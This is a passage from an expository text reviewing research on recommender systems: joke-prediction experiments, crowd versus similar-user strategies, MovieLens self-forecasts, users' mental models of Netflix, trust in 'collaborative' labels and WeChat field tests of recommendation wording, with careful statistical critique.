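where r₁ to r₄ are the four known ratings and the weights b come from people who rated all five jokes. If people who enjoyed one joke usually enjoyed another, the first gets a large weight in predicting the second.

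The system beat the visitors, and Sunstein writes that it also won several other contests involving thousands of people. He calls it "a lot better" than people, but the published figures suggest a smaller lead. *It's No Joke* (2020), which quotes an article in Forbes, describes 75 pairs of people and 33 jokes. Most participants (71 per cent) had known each other for more than five years. Algorithms picked the jokes people found funniest 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for humans. The museum experiment had 61 pairs rather than 75, so the researchers may have added participants or run another experiment.

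These percentages are probably the share of joke pairs that each forecaster put in the right order, since nobody could pick the funniest of eight jokes that often. Random guessing would then score 50 per cent. Eight jokes make 28 pairs, so at these rates the system would get about 17 right, a human 16 and random guessing 14. Four ratings seem to have given both the system and the human only a rough idea of someone's sense of humour.

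A 2008 experiment on films, cited in *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), had a similar result. Active MovieLens members predicted another member's ratings from that member's profile. Collaborative filtering was more accurate on average, though some people predicted more accurately than it did.

No forecaster could get every joke right, because people react differently to the same joke on different days. Rosenbusch, in *How well can psychological science predict laughter?*, reports that a model using many psychological factors predicted people's ratings more closely than their own ratings from another occasion did. This can happen if each rating combines a stable taste with a passing mood, because a forecast contains no mood. If two such ratings of a joke by the same person correlate at 0.5, a forecast that captured the taste exactly would correlate with either rating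 at √0.5, or about 0.71.

### Help that people turned down

Lowens reports in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* that many participants in the joke experiments refused the system's help, even though it would have improved their predictions. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that human recommendations are easier to understand. That belief is about how familiar the process feels, since few people could say exactly how a friend guesses what will make them laugh.

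In a variation of the experiment, people accepted help more often after reading how the algorithm worked. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes the algorithm as matching a person's preferences to those of many others with a similar sense of humour. An explanation like that is itself a "people like you" explanation, so social proof may make a system more acceptable by making it seem less mysterious. But neither Lowens nor Sunstein and Gaffe say how large the increase was.

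People may be unusually reluctant to trust a computer's predictions about jokes. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a 2019 study in which people considered predicting funniness one of the most subjective tasks, and one of those for which they trusted algorithms least. *Do People Like Algorithms?*, by Sunstein and Reisch, covers a wider range of settings and found that people were about evenly divided between choosing a human and choosing an algorithm. A very brief account of the algorithm's data moved opinion strongly towards the algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* reports a similar shift, but also that many people did not change their minds.

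Lowens accepts that refusing the algorithm's help was a mistake in the joke experiments, where the human and the algorithm did the same job. He argues that outside the laboratory, people may have good reason to prefer a human who does more than predict. For example, a friend who recommends a film to Ana may also want to talk about it with her afterwards.

### When similar people beat the crowd

A system can predict Ana's reaction to a joke from how funny everyone found it, or from how funny people with her sense of humour found it. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) compared these approaches in a computer simulation using ratings of 100 jokes. All 14,000 raters had judged every joke, whereas in most such datasets only a small fraction of users have rated even the most popular items. The researchers could therefore predict each person's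 ratings from everyone else's.

In the "whole crowd" strategy, a person averages everybody's ratings. In the "doppelgänger" strategy, they copy the person whose past ratings correlate best with theirs. In the "clique" strategy, they average the ratings of a few of the most similar people, as neighbour-based systems do.

The choice of strategy can change the suggestion. In the researchers' invented example, Sofia is choosing between *Batman* and *Fantastic Four*. Her friend Bob, who gave three other films exactly the same ratings as she did, preferred *Fantastic Four*, by 2.5 to 2. Her five friends on average preferred *Batman*, by 3.2 to 2.6. The ratings of two other friends, John and Linda, also correlate with Sofia's at more than 0.9 over those three films, and both gave *Batman* a 5. Three films are too few to show whether Bob, John or Linda shares her taste.

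The problem gets worse in a large crowd, because some people will look similar by luck. If ratings follow a bell curve, two people with unrelated tastes who have rated five of the same jokes have about a one in 20 chance of a correlation above 0.8. Among 1,000 such strangers, about 50 would seem to share a user's taste. With 20 jokes in common, the chance falls below one in 10,000, so probably none would.

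In the simulation, people with little experience did better by following the crowd, while people with a lot of experience did better by relying mostly on those who seemed similar to them. The amount of experience needed before switching varied greatly between people, depending on how mainstream a person's taste was and how much others differed in their similarity to that person.

A small calculation shows why. If n people each correlate with Ana at m and with one another at r, their average rating correlates with hers at

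m√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula used earlier for MovieLens neighbours is the case where m and r are equal. Suppose the tastes of 100 people correlate with one another at 0.2. They also correlate with Ana's at 0.2 on average if her taste is mainstream, but at only 0.05 if it is unusual. Suppose also that ten of these people have tastes that correlate at 0.3 with hers and with one another. A system with little data may miss them and pick ten who are no more like her than anyone else.

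| Ana's taste | Whole crowd | Ten truly similar people | Ten people picked by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Unusual | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Someone with mainstream taste gains only a little by following the ten people most like her instead of the average of everyone's ratings, and if she picks the wrong ten, she loses more than she could have gained. That average is nearly useless to someone with unusual taste, so she can gain a lot by looking for similar people and has little to lose. Analytis and colleagues found the same pattern in real ratings. For people with mainstream taste whose similarity to others varied little, strategies that relied heavily on similarity never beat the average, even after much experience.

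The table may also explain how a system can predict someone's taste in jokes better than a close friend can. A friend who guesses from their own reactions, which correlate with Ana's at 0.4, would do slightly worse than the average of 100 people who are each only half as similar to her. In the museum, the system had just four ratings from each person, so much of its accuracy probably came from how funny people in general found each joke. If so, "People with your sense of humour liked this" would overstate how much the system relied on similar taste.

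"Most popular" is therefore probably better evidence for a shop's new visitors than "people like you", which becomes more informative for customers with unusual taste and a long history. Choosing similar users reduced the average error on MovieLens by only about 4 per cent, perhaps because it helped a few users a lot and most users little.

### Forecasting your own reaction

The museum visitors predicted someone else's reactions, but a user reading "people like you loved this" has to predict their own. Chen and colleagues divide a person's rating of a film into four parts:

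rating = common appeal + generosity + personal match + noise

Common appeal is what everyone's ratings of the film share, and generosity is how high a person's ratings tend to be. Personal match is how well the film suits that person. Noise is the effect of things nobody can forecast, such as the viewer's mood and company that evening.

One person's report of enjoying something is good evidence that it appeals to people in general. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked people to predict how much they would enjoy a future event. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people predicted better when they knew only how a stranger had reacted than when they had information about the event itself. They believed the information about the event would help them more, which suggests that people may undervalue the experience of others.

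A stranger's reaction could predict Ana's enjoyment better than her own forecast from a description. Suppose that common appeal accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in people's enjoyment and that everyone rates equally generously. Two people's reactions will then correlate at 0.4, so Ana's forecast must correlate with her enjoyment at more than 0.4 to be more useful than one stranger's report. In Sharma and Cosley's music experiment, willingness to try an artist correlated with later liking at only 0.17.

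Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about people's own forecasts. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate films they said they had not seen. Members left 98.8 per cent of the three million prompts unanswered, but made 26,020 guesses. For 551 of these guesses, 277 members later rated the film, at least a day and typically about two months after guessing. The researchers compared each guess with MovieLens's own prediction and with those of systems they trained on up to 33 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before guessing.

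| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All the systems' forecasts combined with other data | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item-to-item method | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

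Members' guesses clearly beat every system on correlation and average error. The last column is less decisive because it covers only the 77 members who later gave different ratings to at least two films. On that measure, members' guesses beat MovieLens's own prediction, but their lead over the trained systems could be due to chance. For ratings entered three months or more after the guess, the trained systems ordered the films better than the members did, but that comparison covers only 27 members.

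The researchers subtracted what the film's average and the member's own average would predict, which left mostly personal match and noise. Members' guesses correlated at 0.63 with what remained, compared with at most 0.47 for the systems, so members weren't just repeating a film's reputation.

MovieLens's weak result is partly due to which films members were judging. Most were among the hundred it ranked highest for the member, so its predictions were nearly all high and close together. Members later gave the films it predicted at five stars an average of 3.8, slightly below the 4.0 they gave those it predicted at four and a half. Choosing the highest scores also selects the overestimates, as with LIBRA's charts of neighbours' ratings. Films that members themselves guessed they would give five stars later averaged 4.5.

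A guess could also influence the later rating if members tried to be consistent. To test this, the researchers used 238 cases in which a member had rated the film at least a month earlier, usually years earlier, but now said they had not seen it. These guesses couldn't have influenced the earlier ratings, and they still correlated with them at 0.67. Some members may have guessed better because they half remembered the film. The systems did as well or slightly better in these cases, at 0.69 to 0.73. They had more data because the films were older and had more ratings, and the members had rated more films.

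The 551 cases are only about 2 per cent of all the guesses, and they include too many high ones. Members later rated about 10 per cent of the films they had guessed at five stars, but only 0.6 per cent of those they had guessed at one. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating, the members' guesses were still more accurate than the systems' predictions. That correction works only if the recorded data capture the reasons people watched some films and not others. MovieLens members are also film enthusiasts, and those who answer such a prompt may know their own taste unusually well.

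### What each forecaster knew

The studies gave people very different information:

| Study | Whose reaction people predicted | What they had to go on | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeomans and colleagues | A stranger's, friend's or relative's | The full joke, their own reaction and a few of the other person's ratings | The system |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Their own | Information about the event, or one stranger's reaction | The stranger's reaction |
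| Chen and colleagues | Their own | The film's title and poster, and anything they had already heard | The person, except in ordering films, where the trained systems were about level |

The first and last results don't conflict, because museum visitors knew everything about the joke but had to guess at someone else's sense of humour, while MovieLens members knew less about the film but more about their own taste, including taste they had never expressed in a rating. If the joke figures are also shares of correctly ordered pairs, people's accuracy varied more than the systems'. People scored 57 per cent when predicting someone else's taste and 72 per cent when predicting their own, while the joke system scored 61 per cent and the trained film systems 64 to 67 per cent. This comparison is only rough because jokes and films are so different.

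Jokes are poorly suited to testing how well people predict their own enjoyment, because anyone who knows enough about a joke to judge it has already heard it. With films, books and holidays, people can learn a good deal before they choose.

Gilbert's result is harder to reconcile with the film study, since both concern people's own reactions. The results probably differ because MovieLens members could use other people's reports as well as their own judgement, while Gilbert's participants had to rely on one or the other. The members may have read reviews, or heard about the film from a friend with similar taste, so the film study doesn't show that people would predict well without other people's opinions. It also doesn't follow from Gilbert's result that a stranger's report is a better guide than everything a person might know.

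Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which people forecast their reactions to assigned items and then try them. Assigning the items would remove the problem that people mostly watch what they expect to like. If some participants saw only a description, others only a stranger's rating, and others both, the experiment could also show how much each kind of information contributes.

For now, "people like you liked it" appears most useful to someone who knows little about the item, such as Ana looking at an unfamiliar book cover. If the item is a film and she has seen the trailer and knows the director's other work, her own expectation may be the better guide. The film study did not test a method that averages the ratings of similar users, so it can't show how such an average would compare with a viewer's own expectation.

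A site can also combine members' guesses with computer forecasts. When the researchers added the guesses to all the systems' forecasts and other data, the average squared error fell by 26 per cent. Members' earlier guesses about other films did not clearly improve the results, so a site would have to ask about each film separately, and MovieLens members ignored nearly all such questions.

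## What users believe the system did, and which method they trust

In the joke experiments, people accepted the algorithm's help more often after reading how it worked. What users think a system does can therefore affect whether they follow its advice, even if they are wrong. Researchers use the term "mental model" for a person's idea of how a system works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. *Mental Models, Explanations, Visualizations* (Kunkel, 2023) reports two studies of people's mental models of recommender systems.

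### Ten people draw Netflix

For the first study, published in 2020, Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler interviewed ten regular Netflix users aged 19 to 31. Each looked for a comedy while thinking aloud, explained how they would tell Netflix that they hadn't liked it, and drew how they thought the system worked. The researchers chose people who differed from one another, including a man with little technical knowledge and another who worked in computer science. The interviews can therefore show different ways users picture the system, but not how common each one is.

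All ten users described roughly the same four steps: Netflix collects data about a user, builds a profile, makes comparisons and picks suggestions. They disagreed about what it compares. Three thought it compared films, for example by their actors. Two thought it compared users, and four mentioned both, so at least six of the ten descriptions included other people.

Users had different ideas of who these other people were. One woman drew a crowd of users connected to a stick figure that chose a film for her. Another believed that Netflix took into account what her Facebook friends had watched, an idea the researchers treat as unfounded. A third felt that her own preferences played no part and that Netflix just showed her whatever people were talking about.

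The woman who drew the crowd compared Netflix to Amazon, where she had read that users "bought something together". Amazon's method actually compares products, but she seems to have read the label as a description of the method and applied it to Netflix. Ngo and colleagues add that people can't tell from Amazon's wording how to influence their suggestions. Ana can't change what other customers bought the way she can change her own ratings.

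Netflix also displayed a match score beside its suggestions, and nobody was sure what it measured. One man quoted it as "91% match – whatever that means". The score could have meant that Ana resembles the people who liked the film, that the film resembles others she has watched, or that she has a 91 per cent chance of enjoying it.

Nearly all participants distrusted Netflix to some degree, and several suspected it of favouring its own productions. That suspicion is about the company's motives, so explaining the method better might not remove it. Ana could believe Netflix compares her with millions of viewers and still think it adjusts the results afterwards. The researchers don't report whether people who pictured other users trusted Netflix more than those who pictured a comparison of films.

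### What 170 people did with 35 cards

In the second study, from 2021, Kunkel and three colleagues recruited 170 people online, aged 18 to 67. Each chose one of eight familiar systems, such as Netflix's top picks or Spotify's weekly playlist, and described how it worked by sorting cards into up to seven steps. Sixteen cards named things that recommender systems do, and twelve were decoys, such as "Employees suggest items to me". The other seven were blank or showed a question mark. A clustering program then grouped people with similar arrangements.

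| How the group arranged the cards | People | Cards used | Transparency, 1 to 5 | Trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By topic | 66 | 8.5 | 3.76 | 3.85 |
| In order, from data to suggestions | 79 | 16.8 | 4.09 | 4.04 |
| In no clear order | 25 | 31.6 | 3.88 | 4.20 |

The last group was the most inclined to describe the system as humanlike, and Kunkel concludes that people who see a system this way tend to trust it more. The evidence for this is weak. The gap in trust between the first and last groups is 0.35 points, with a margin of error of about 0.6. People in the last group also used nearly all the cards, including at least eight or nine of the twelve decoys on average. Some of them may have had elaborate ideas about how the system works, but others may have dragged everything across just to finish the task.

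Kunkel uses "social-focused" to mean that this group saw the system as a kind of person, not that they thought it consulted other people. Only two cards, "Calculating a similarity score between users" and "Presenting items that other users liked in the past", mentioned other users. The published results group people by their whole arrangement of cards and don't give the number who used either one. The study therefore can't show how common the "people like you" picture is, or whether it makes people more trusting.

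The study by Kunkel and his colleagues shows that users can feel informed about a system without being informed. All three groups rated the transparency of their chosen system at about 4 out of 5, but rated their own knowledge of recommender systems between 1.6 and 2.2. The researchers suggest that people had made up explanations that satisfied them. Anyone who surveys users about whether they understand a system could easily mistake this satisfaction for understanding.

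The researchers couldn't tell whether the answers were right, because companies such as Netflix and Spotify don't reveal exactly how their systems work. The designers of MovieLens, by contrast, knew that users who believed it matched genres were mistaken.

### Three labels for the same films

Researchers can also tell people which method a system uses and see how they react. In *User Trust in Recommendation Systems*, Liao, Sundar and Walther (2022) presented a prototype film recommender to 226 people as using collaborative, content-based or demographic filtering, which relies on details such as age and gender.

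Each version gave either good or bad recommendations, which made six groups of about 38 people. Penn State's *Subtle signals can influence whether people trust online recommendations* (2022) explains that the recommendations did not depend on the stated method. The versions differed only in their labels and in short descriptions of how they supposedly worked.

People trusted the system labelled collaborative most and the one labelled demographic least. They also thought the collaborative system's recommendations were better than the content-based system's, although the films were no different. The collaborative label helped whether the films were good or bad, though people may still have noticed the bad ones. A company with a poor system could therefore gain trust by calling it collaborative, and users would have trouble checking whether this was true.

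People tended to credit themselves when the collaborative or content-based system suggested good films, but blamed the system when it suggested bad ones. Taking the credit is odd with collaborative filtering. If Ana enjoys film D, she may credit her own careful ratings, even though Ben and Carla supplied most of the evidence.

Sundar takes the result as a sign that social endorsement is powerful. But the collaborative description mentioned both other people and their similar taste, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Including a system described as recommending whatever is most popular would have helped separate them. The experiment also had no group without a description, so the collaborative description may have raised trust, or the other two may have lowered it.

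The demographic system had another disadvantage. According to Penn State, participants first filled in either a questionnaire about their taste in films or a survey about themselves. If the demographic group filled in the survey, they had good reason to doubt that a system could choose films for them from their age and gender.

The result also seems to conflict with the earlier experiment by Kunkel and colleagues, in which people trusted a human adviser marked as having similar taste no more than they trusted a computer. But that adviser was a single stranger in the next room, and people may reasonably put more trust in the thousands of similar users a collaborative system can draw on.

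### A high match, and people who enjoy thinking

Liao and Sundar ran a related shopping experiment in *When E-Commerce Personalization Systems Show and Tell* (2022). They told some of their 469 participants that a product matched their preferences, and told others that people like them had endorsed it. The recommendation also showed a low, medium or high percentage match.

Half the products were search products, whose quality a shopper can check before buying, as with the capacity of a memory card. The others were experience products, such as wine, which people can judge only by trying them. Including two control groups, there were 14 groups of about 34 people each.

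For search products, people responded better to the collaborative recommendation. For experience products, they preferred the content-based one if it had a high percentage. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that it seemed more transparent.

The second result depended on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. For experience products with a high match, people who scored high on this trait preferred content-based recommendations, while those who scored low preferred collaborative ones. A wine shop might therefore do better to tell high scorers about the grape and low scorers about the people who bought the wine.

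The experiment was fairly small for detecting an effect like this. Only two of the 14 groups, about 67 people, saw an experience product with a high match. If half of them scored high on need for cognition, each method had about 17 high scorers and 17 low scorers. The difference between the averages of two groups of 17 has a margin of error of about two thirds of a standard deviation, the typical spread of people's answers. The finding compares two such differences, so its margin is closer to a whole standard deviation. An analysis that used everyone's exact scores could narrow this somewhat. But in the music experiment, naming a close friend instead of a random one made a difference of only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

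Liao and Sundar found the same pattern when they analyzed the percentage people perceived instead of the percentage they had been shown. This makes it less likely that the result depends on how the match was measured. But both analyses used the same participants, so the second isn't a separate test of the finding.

The results of the two Penn State experiments also seem to conflict. Films are experience products, yet in the film experiment people trusted the collaborative system more than the content-based one. The match percentages in the shopping experiment may explain the difference, since content-based recommendations did well there only when the percentage was high. A high percentage gives people a reason to believe that the system has identified their taste, while a general description of the method may not. The film experiment also measured trust in the system, which is different from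 liking a product it suggests.

The percentage shown with a content-based recommendation measured how well the product matched the shopper's preferences, while the one shown with a collaborative recommendation measured how strongly other users endorsed it. If Ana is told that 90 per cent of similar customers endorse a wine, she still doesn't know how similar they are to her or how many of them there are.

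### A shortcut or a sensible guess?

Sundar's research group attributes the appeal of collaborative recommendations to the "bandwagon effect", a form of social proof in which people use a product's popularity as a mental shortcut. *The bandwagon effect of collaborative filtering technology* (2008) describes an early pilot study on a shopping site, in which people's attitudes to products and intentions to buy them followed what they thought other people's opinions were.

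The need-for-cognition result fits this explanation well. People who dislike effortful thinking should rely more on shortcuts, and they were the ones who preferred collaborative recommendations for experience products.

But it can also be reasonable to follow other people. Most shoppers want the same things from a memory card, so other customers' approval is strong evidence that Ana will be satisfied with it. Tastes in wine differ more. By the formula used earlier for neighbours, if people's opinions of memory cards correlate at 0.6, the average opinion of ten customers will correlate with Ana's at 0.75. If opinions of wine correlate at only 0.2, it falls to 0.38. A careful shopper would so pay more attention to other customers when buying a memory card than when buying wine, and participants likewise preferred collaborative recommendations for search products.

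Psychologists often test for a shortcut by measuring a step in between. In this case, they would ask people how popular they think the product is, and then estimate

effect through popularity = a × b

where a is how much the label raises a product's perceived popularity, and b is how much higher people rate a product for each extra point of perceived popularity. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, then 0.3 points of the label's effect would seem to come from popularity.

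The weak point is b, because researchers can't randomly assign what people believe about popularity. They can randomly assign labels, so they can be fairly confident that the label caused the change in perceived popularity. But Ana may like a bottle of wine because of its picture and then assume that other people like it too, which would make b positive even if she had used no shortcut.

Kunkel used this kind of analysis in the experiment that compared human advisers' explanations with a system's. He estimates that people would have rated the system's films about half a star higher on a five-star scale if the system had explained them as well as the humans did. But participants rated both the films and the explanations after watching, so those who enjoyed a film may have rated its explanation higher for that reason.

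Changing the number of other people would be a better test. If the shortcut is that whatever many people choose must be good, 10,000 buyers should persuade more than 100. In the music experiment, larger numbers of likes did not make people keener to try an artist. Liao and Sundar came closer to this test by varying the strength of the endorsement, but in their summary a higher percentage helped only for content-based recommendations of experience products. Researchers could also give some people only a few seconds to decide, since people in a hurry should rely more on shortcuts.

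The data so far fit the bandwagon explanation but don't show that it is right. Shoppers seem to respond to the idea that people like them have endorsed a product, at least for some products, but they may have good reasons to.

### How well established the personal differences are

If people who enjoy thinking do want different explanations, a site could in principle choose the wording for each user. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) looked for such differences in 124 papers published from 2017 to 2022, which reported 158 user studies of explanations. Only 31 of the papers tested whether people's characteristics changed how an explanation affected them. Those 31 papers reported 165 findings on this question, about characteristics ranging from age to personality.

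Six papers reported 17 results on need for cognition, and only two of those results showed an effect. Even if the trait made no difference, 17 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce two or more positive results about a fifth of the time. But many of these studies may have been too small to detect a modest effect, so the survey doesn't show that need for cognition is irrelevant.

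Wardatzky and colleagues even list Liao and Sundar's paper among those that found no effect on how good people thought the explanation was. Both this and the paper's own summary could be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that people who enjoy thinking rate content-based recommendations at 5 and collaborative ones at 4, while everyone else does the reverse. Both groups then average 4.5, so need for cognition has no effect overall, though it reverses which method people prefer. A survey that records only whether a trait had an overall effect can miss this.

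The evidence is better for social awareness, which is roughly how attentive people are to others' points of view. All three papers that tested whether it affects trust found that it does, as did all three that tested whether it affects how transparent the system seems. It could plausibly matter for explanations that cite other people. However, most of the work came from one research team studying recommendations of places to visit or stay, so other teams need to repeat it with other kinds of recommendations.

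Wardatzky and colleagues found only one replication in the 124 papers. It used participants in India and found that extraversion affected how persuasive the explanations were, which the original study had not found. The two groups of participants also differed in their balance of men and women, so nationality may not explain the different results.

The survey contains little evidence about social-proof explanations. Only 10 of its 165 findings came from systems that used collaborative filtering alone, compared with 107 from content-based ones. Typical participants were also educated people in their twenties or thirties living in the United States. A shop that changed its wording to suit each customer's personality would be acting on very little evidence, and it would have to collect or guess at sensitive information.

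### Who, how many and how alike

"People like you loved D" leaves Ana to guess who these people are, how many there are, and what makes them like her. She could be right about one and wrong about the others. Most experiments have tested whether such details change what people accept or trust, not what people imagine when the details are missing.

| What Ana may misread | Effect on acceptance or trust | What people imagine |
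|---|---|---|
| Who the others are | Tested with friends and crowds in the music experiment | Ten Netflix users described them in interviews |
| How many there are | Tested with numbers of neighbours on MovieLens and numbers of likes for music | Not measured in these studies |
| What the likeness consists of | Tested with correlations on MovieLens and with stated methods for films | Netflix users could not explain the match score |

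The most direct test has been of which kind of similarity people trust. In the film experiment, they trusted a system that supposedly matched them with others by taste more than one that supposedly used age and gender. But neither label indicated how close the match was. MovieLens users, who found an average correlation of 0.4 unconvincing, may have expected "people like you" to be more similar to them.

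Numbers are the least understood of the three. The number of neighbours made little difference to people on MovieLens, perhaps because they already imagined a large group, or because they didn't care how large it was. Researchers could find out by showing people the plain sentence and asking them to guess the number before revealing it. On a site like MovieLens, they could compare each guess with the number of neighbours the system used. They could also ask how many films people think they have in common with those neighbours. In Ana's case, the correct answers would be two people and three films.

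## Field tests of "people who like this also like" on WeChat

Liao and colleagues found that people trusted a film recommender more when its label mentioned others with similar taste, but they did not test whether a label's wording changes what people click on in a real service. Gai and Klesse tested this in *Making Recommendations More Effective Through Framings* (2019). They ran six experiments comparing a user-based statement, such as "People who like this also like", with an item-based one, such as "Similar to this item". Two were field tests on WeChat, the most popular app in China, and the other four were online studies with paintings and books.

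### Two links at the end of an article

The field tests used the WeChat account of Jijitang, a company that sends its subscribers articles about social science research every weekday. For the first test, in 2017, the researchers picked 71 old articles with no more than 400 reads each, compared with the company's average of 3,071. They randomly assigned 31 to the user-based sentence "People who like this article also like" and 31 to the item-based sentence "More analyses of scientific research". The remaining nine got no promotion. On each of 31 days, the headline article ended with two links, one under each sentence, and the researchers varied which came first.

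They calculated the click-through rate of each suggested article as

(reads now − reads before the test) / reads of the headline article × 100

If an old article goes from 300 reads to 320 and 3,000 people open the headline article, the rate is 0.67 per cent. The formula counts every new read, including any from a search or a shared link, but these were probably rare, because the nine unpromoted articles only went from an average of 274 reads to 275. The formula also divides by everyone who opened the headline article, although only people who reached the end could see the links, so the rate among those people must have been higher.

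The user-based sentence had a click-through rate of 0.72 per cent and the item-based one 0.51 per cent, a difference of 0.21 percentage points, or 41 per cent in relative terms. For a headline article with 3,000 readers, that means about 22 clicks instead of 15.

Readers who had just finished one research article may not have wanted "more" of the same. The researchers therefore ran a second test 14 months later with the item-based sentence "Similar to this article". They used new articles, 33 for each sentence, and the account had grown from about 70,000 subscribers to 107,000. The user-based sentence did better again, at 1.25 per cent compared with 1.06 per cent, which is 18 per cent higher.

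### Outliers and repeated counts

The second result depends on how the researchers analysed the data. In this table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below .05.

| Test | Articles included | User-based | Item-based | Estimated difference (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
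| First | All but one outlier | 0.72% | 0.51% | +0.22 | below .001 |
| First | All | 1.26% | 0.56% | +0.70 | .002 |
| Second | All but one outlier, adjusted for year | 1.25% | 1.06% | +0.19 | .015 |
| Second | All but one outlier, not adjusted | 1.01% | 0.88% | +0.14 | .075 |
| Second | All | – | – | −0.32 | .262 |

Each test had one article that was far more popular than the others, with a rate of 19 per cent in the first and 24 per cent in the second. The first outlier had the user-based sentence, so leaving it out made the result less favourable to the researchers' hypothesis. The second had the item-based sentence, and if it is included, the user-based sentence no longer does better. Leaving out both is defensible, since a single article can outweigh the rest, but rates this high also suggest that an article's title or subject can matter far more than the sentence above it.

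The adjustment for year is also reasonable. Articles published in 2018 attracted fewer clicks than older ones, and by chance more of them had the user-based sentence. The rates of 1.25 and 1.06 per cent are estimates for the older articles, as a table in Gai's doctoral thesis, *Contextualized Consumers* (2020), shows. Without the adjustment, the difference is not statistically significant.

Both tests also treated overlapping measurements as separate evidence. The researchers recorded each article's cumulative reads after one, two and three days and after two weeks. About four fifths of the new reads came on the first day, so the four rates for an article overlap heavily. The analysis allowed for differences between days but not for this overlap. At worst, if the four rates contain no more information than one, the margins of error should be about twice as large, which would raise p from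 below .001 to roughly .07 in the first test and from .015 to roughly .23 in the second. Tens of thousands of people opened the headline articles, but each sentence appeared with only about 30 suggested articles, and some of those were bound to be more appealing than others.

Readers willing to open only one more article also had to choose between the two links, so the user-based sentence may have drawn clicks that would otherwise have gone to the other link. A company that put the user-based sentence above both links might therefore gain fewer clicks than the difference suggests, or none. To find out, it would have to show some readers only user-based sentences and others only item-based ones.

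### What readers took the sentences to mean

Gai and Klesse also surveyed 780 of the account's subscribers. Each read one of the two sentences from the first test and rated eight statements about how the recommendation worked, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Four statements were about matching articles and four about matching readers' tastes.

| Average agreement | User-based sentence | Item-based sentence |
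|---|---|---|
| The system matches articles | 4.83 | 4.82 |
| The system matches tastes | 4.38 | 4.18 |

The researchers argue that the user-based sentence gives readers a double guarantee, that the suggestion goes with what they have just read and that people who share their taste like it. The survey supports this only weakly. The difference of 0.20 in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who saw "More analyses of scientific research" also tended to agree that the system matched tastes, although that sentence doesn't mention other readers. Many subscribers may assume that any recommendation is personal, whatever its label.

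The researchers also didn't know which of the people they surveyed had seen the links or clicked on them, so the survey can't show that the idea of matched tastes caused the extra clicks. The user-based sentence also says twice that people like something, while "Similar to this article" contains no praise. Testing a third sentence, such as "You may also like", would have helped separate the effect of praise from that of mentioning other people.

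In two pilot studies in Gai's thesis, people answered a more direct question. After a video or a song, they read one of the two kinds of sentence and chose what the next suggestion was based on.

| Sentence | People | Matching products | Matching tastes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, user-based | 56 | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| Video, item-based | 61 | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| Song, user-based | 93 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
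| Song, item-based | 86 | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The user-based wording made more people think the system had matched tastes, but most still thought it had matched products. They would be roughly right about a method like Amazon's, which compares products by who bought them. Few people who see "people who like this also like" seem to imagine the system looking for readers like themselves.

### Experienced users, dull books and the wrong crowd

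The other four experiments tested whether the user-based statement loses its advantage under certain conditions. In one, 403 people in the United States browsed 50 paintings and marked the ones they liked. After each like, a button appeared with either "People who like this painting also like" or "Similar painting to this", and clicking it showed another painting. On average, people clicked 46.6 per cent of the user-based buttons and 43.2 per cent of the item-based ones.

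The advantage was largest among people who never went to art museums. A later experiment with 316 people and 57 forthcoming books found a similar pattern for visits to bookshops. Its user-based statement came with the share of men and women among the people who liked the book. The book figures in this table cover books that appealed mostly to the participant's own gender and some that appealed equally to both.

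| How often people visit | Paintings: user-based lead (points) | Books: user-based lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | +7.8 | +8.9 |
| Seldom | +5.6 | +4.0 |
| Sometimes | +3.4 | −0.9 |
| Often | +1.1 | −5.7 |
| Very often | −1.1 | −10.6 |

These figures come from straight lines fitted to all the answers, not from separate measurements of each group. The paper prints the last figure for books as −1.61, but the equal steps down the column and the test statistic both suggest it should be −10.61.

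Gai and Klesse suggest that people who know a field well see their own taste as unusual and doubt that one shared favourite is enough to match them with anyone. Such people are right to doubt it, because one shared painting is even weaker evidence of similar taste than the three films Ana shares with Ben.

The painting results are less certain than they look because the researchers randomly assigned people to a sentence but analysed the click rate of each painting. A few people who click on everything can raise the rates of all 50 paintings at once, which this analysis doesn't account for. If people's click rates typically varied by 30 percentage points, the average lead of 3.4 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

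The book experiment found no overall advantage. For the books in the table, the user-based statement averaged 2.75 points lower than the item-based one, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of an advantage may be because the participants visited bookshops more often than those in the painting experiment visited museums.

The remaining two experiments tested whether the explanation's effect depends on how attractive the starting item is. If Ana finds a novel dull, she has little reason to care what else its readers looked at. In the first experiment, 50 people saw six novels, each with a suggested book, and rated how likely they were to click on the suggestion, from 1 to 10. "Customers who viewed this book also viewed" scored 0.87 points higher than "Similar to this item" when the starting novel was fairly attractive, but had no clear advantage when the novel was average or unattractive.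 But each explanation appeared with only three starting novels, so the result may reflect those particular books.

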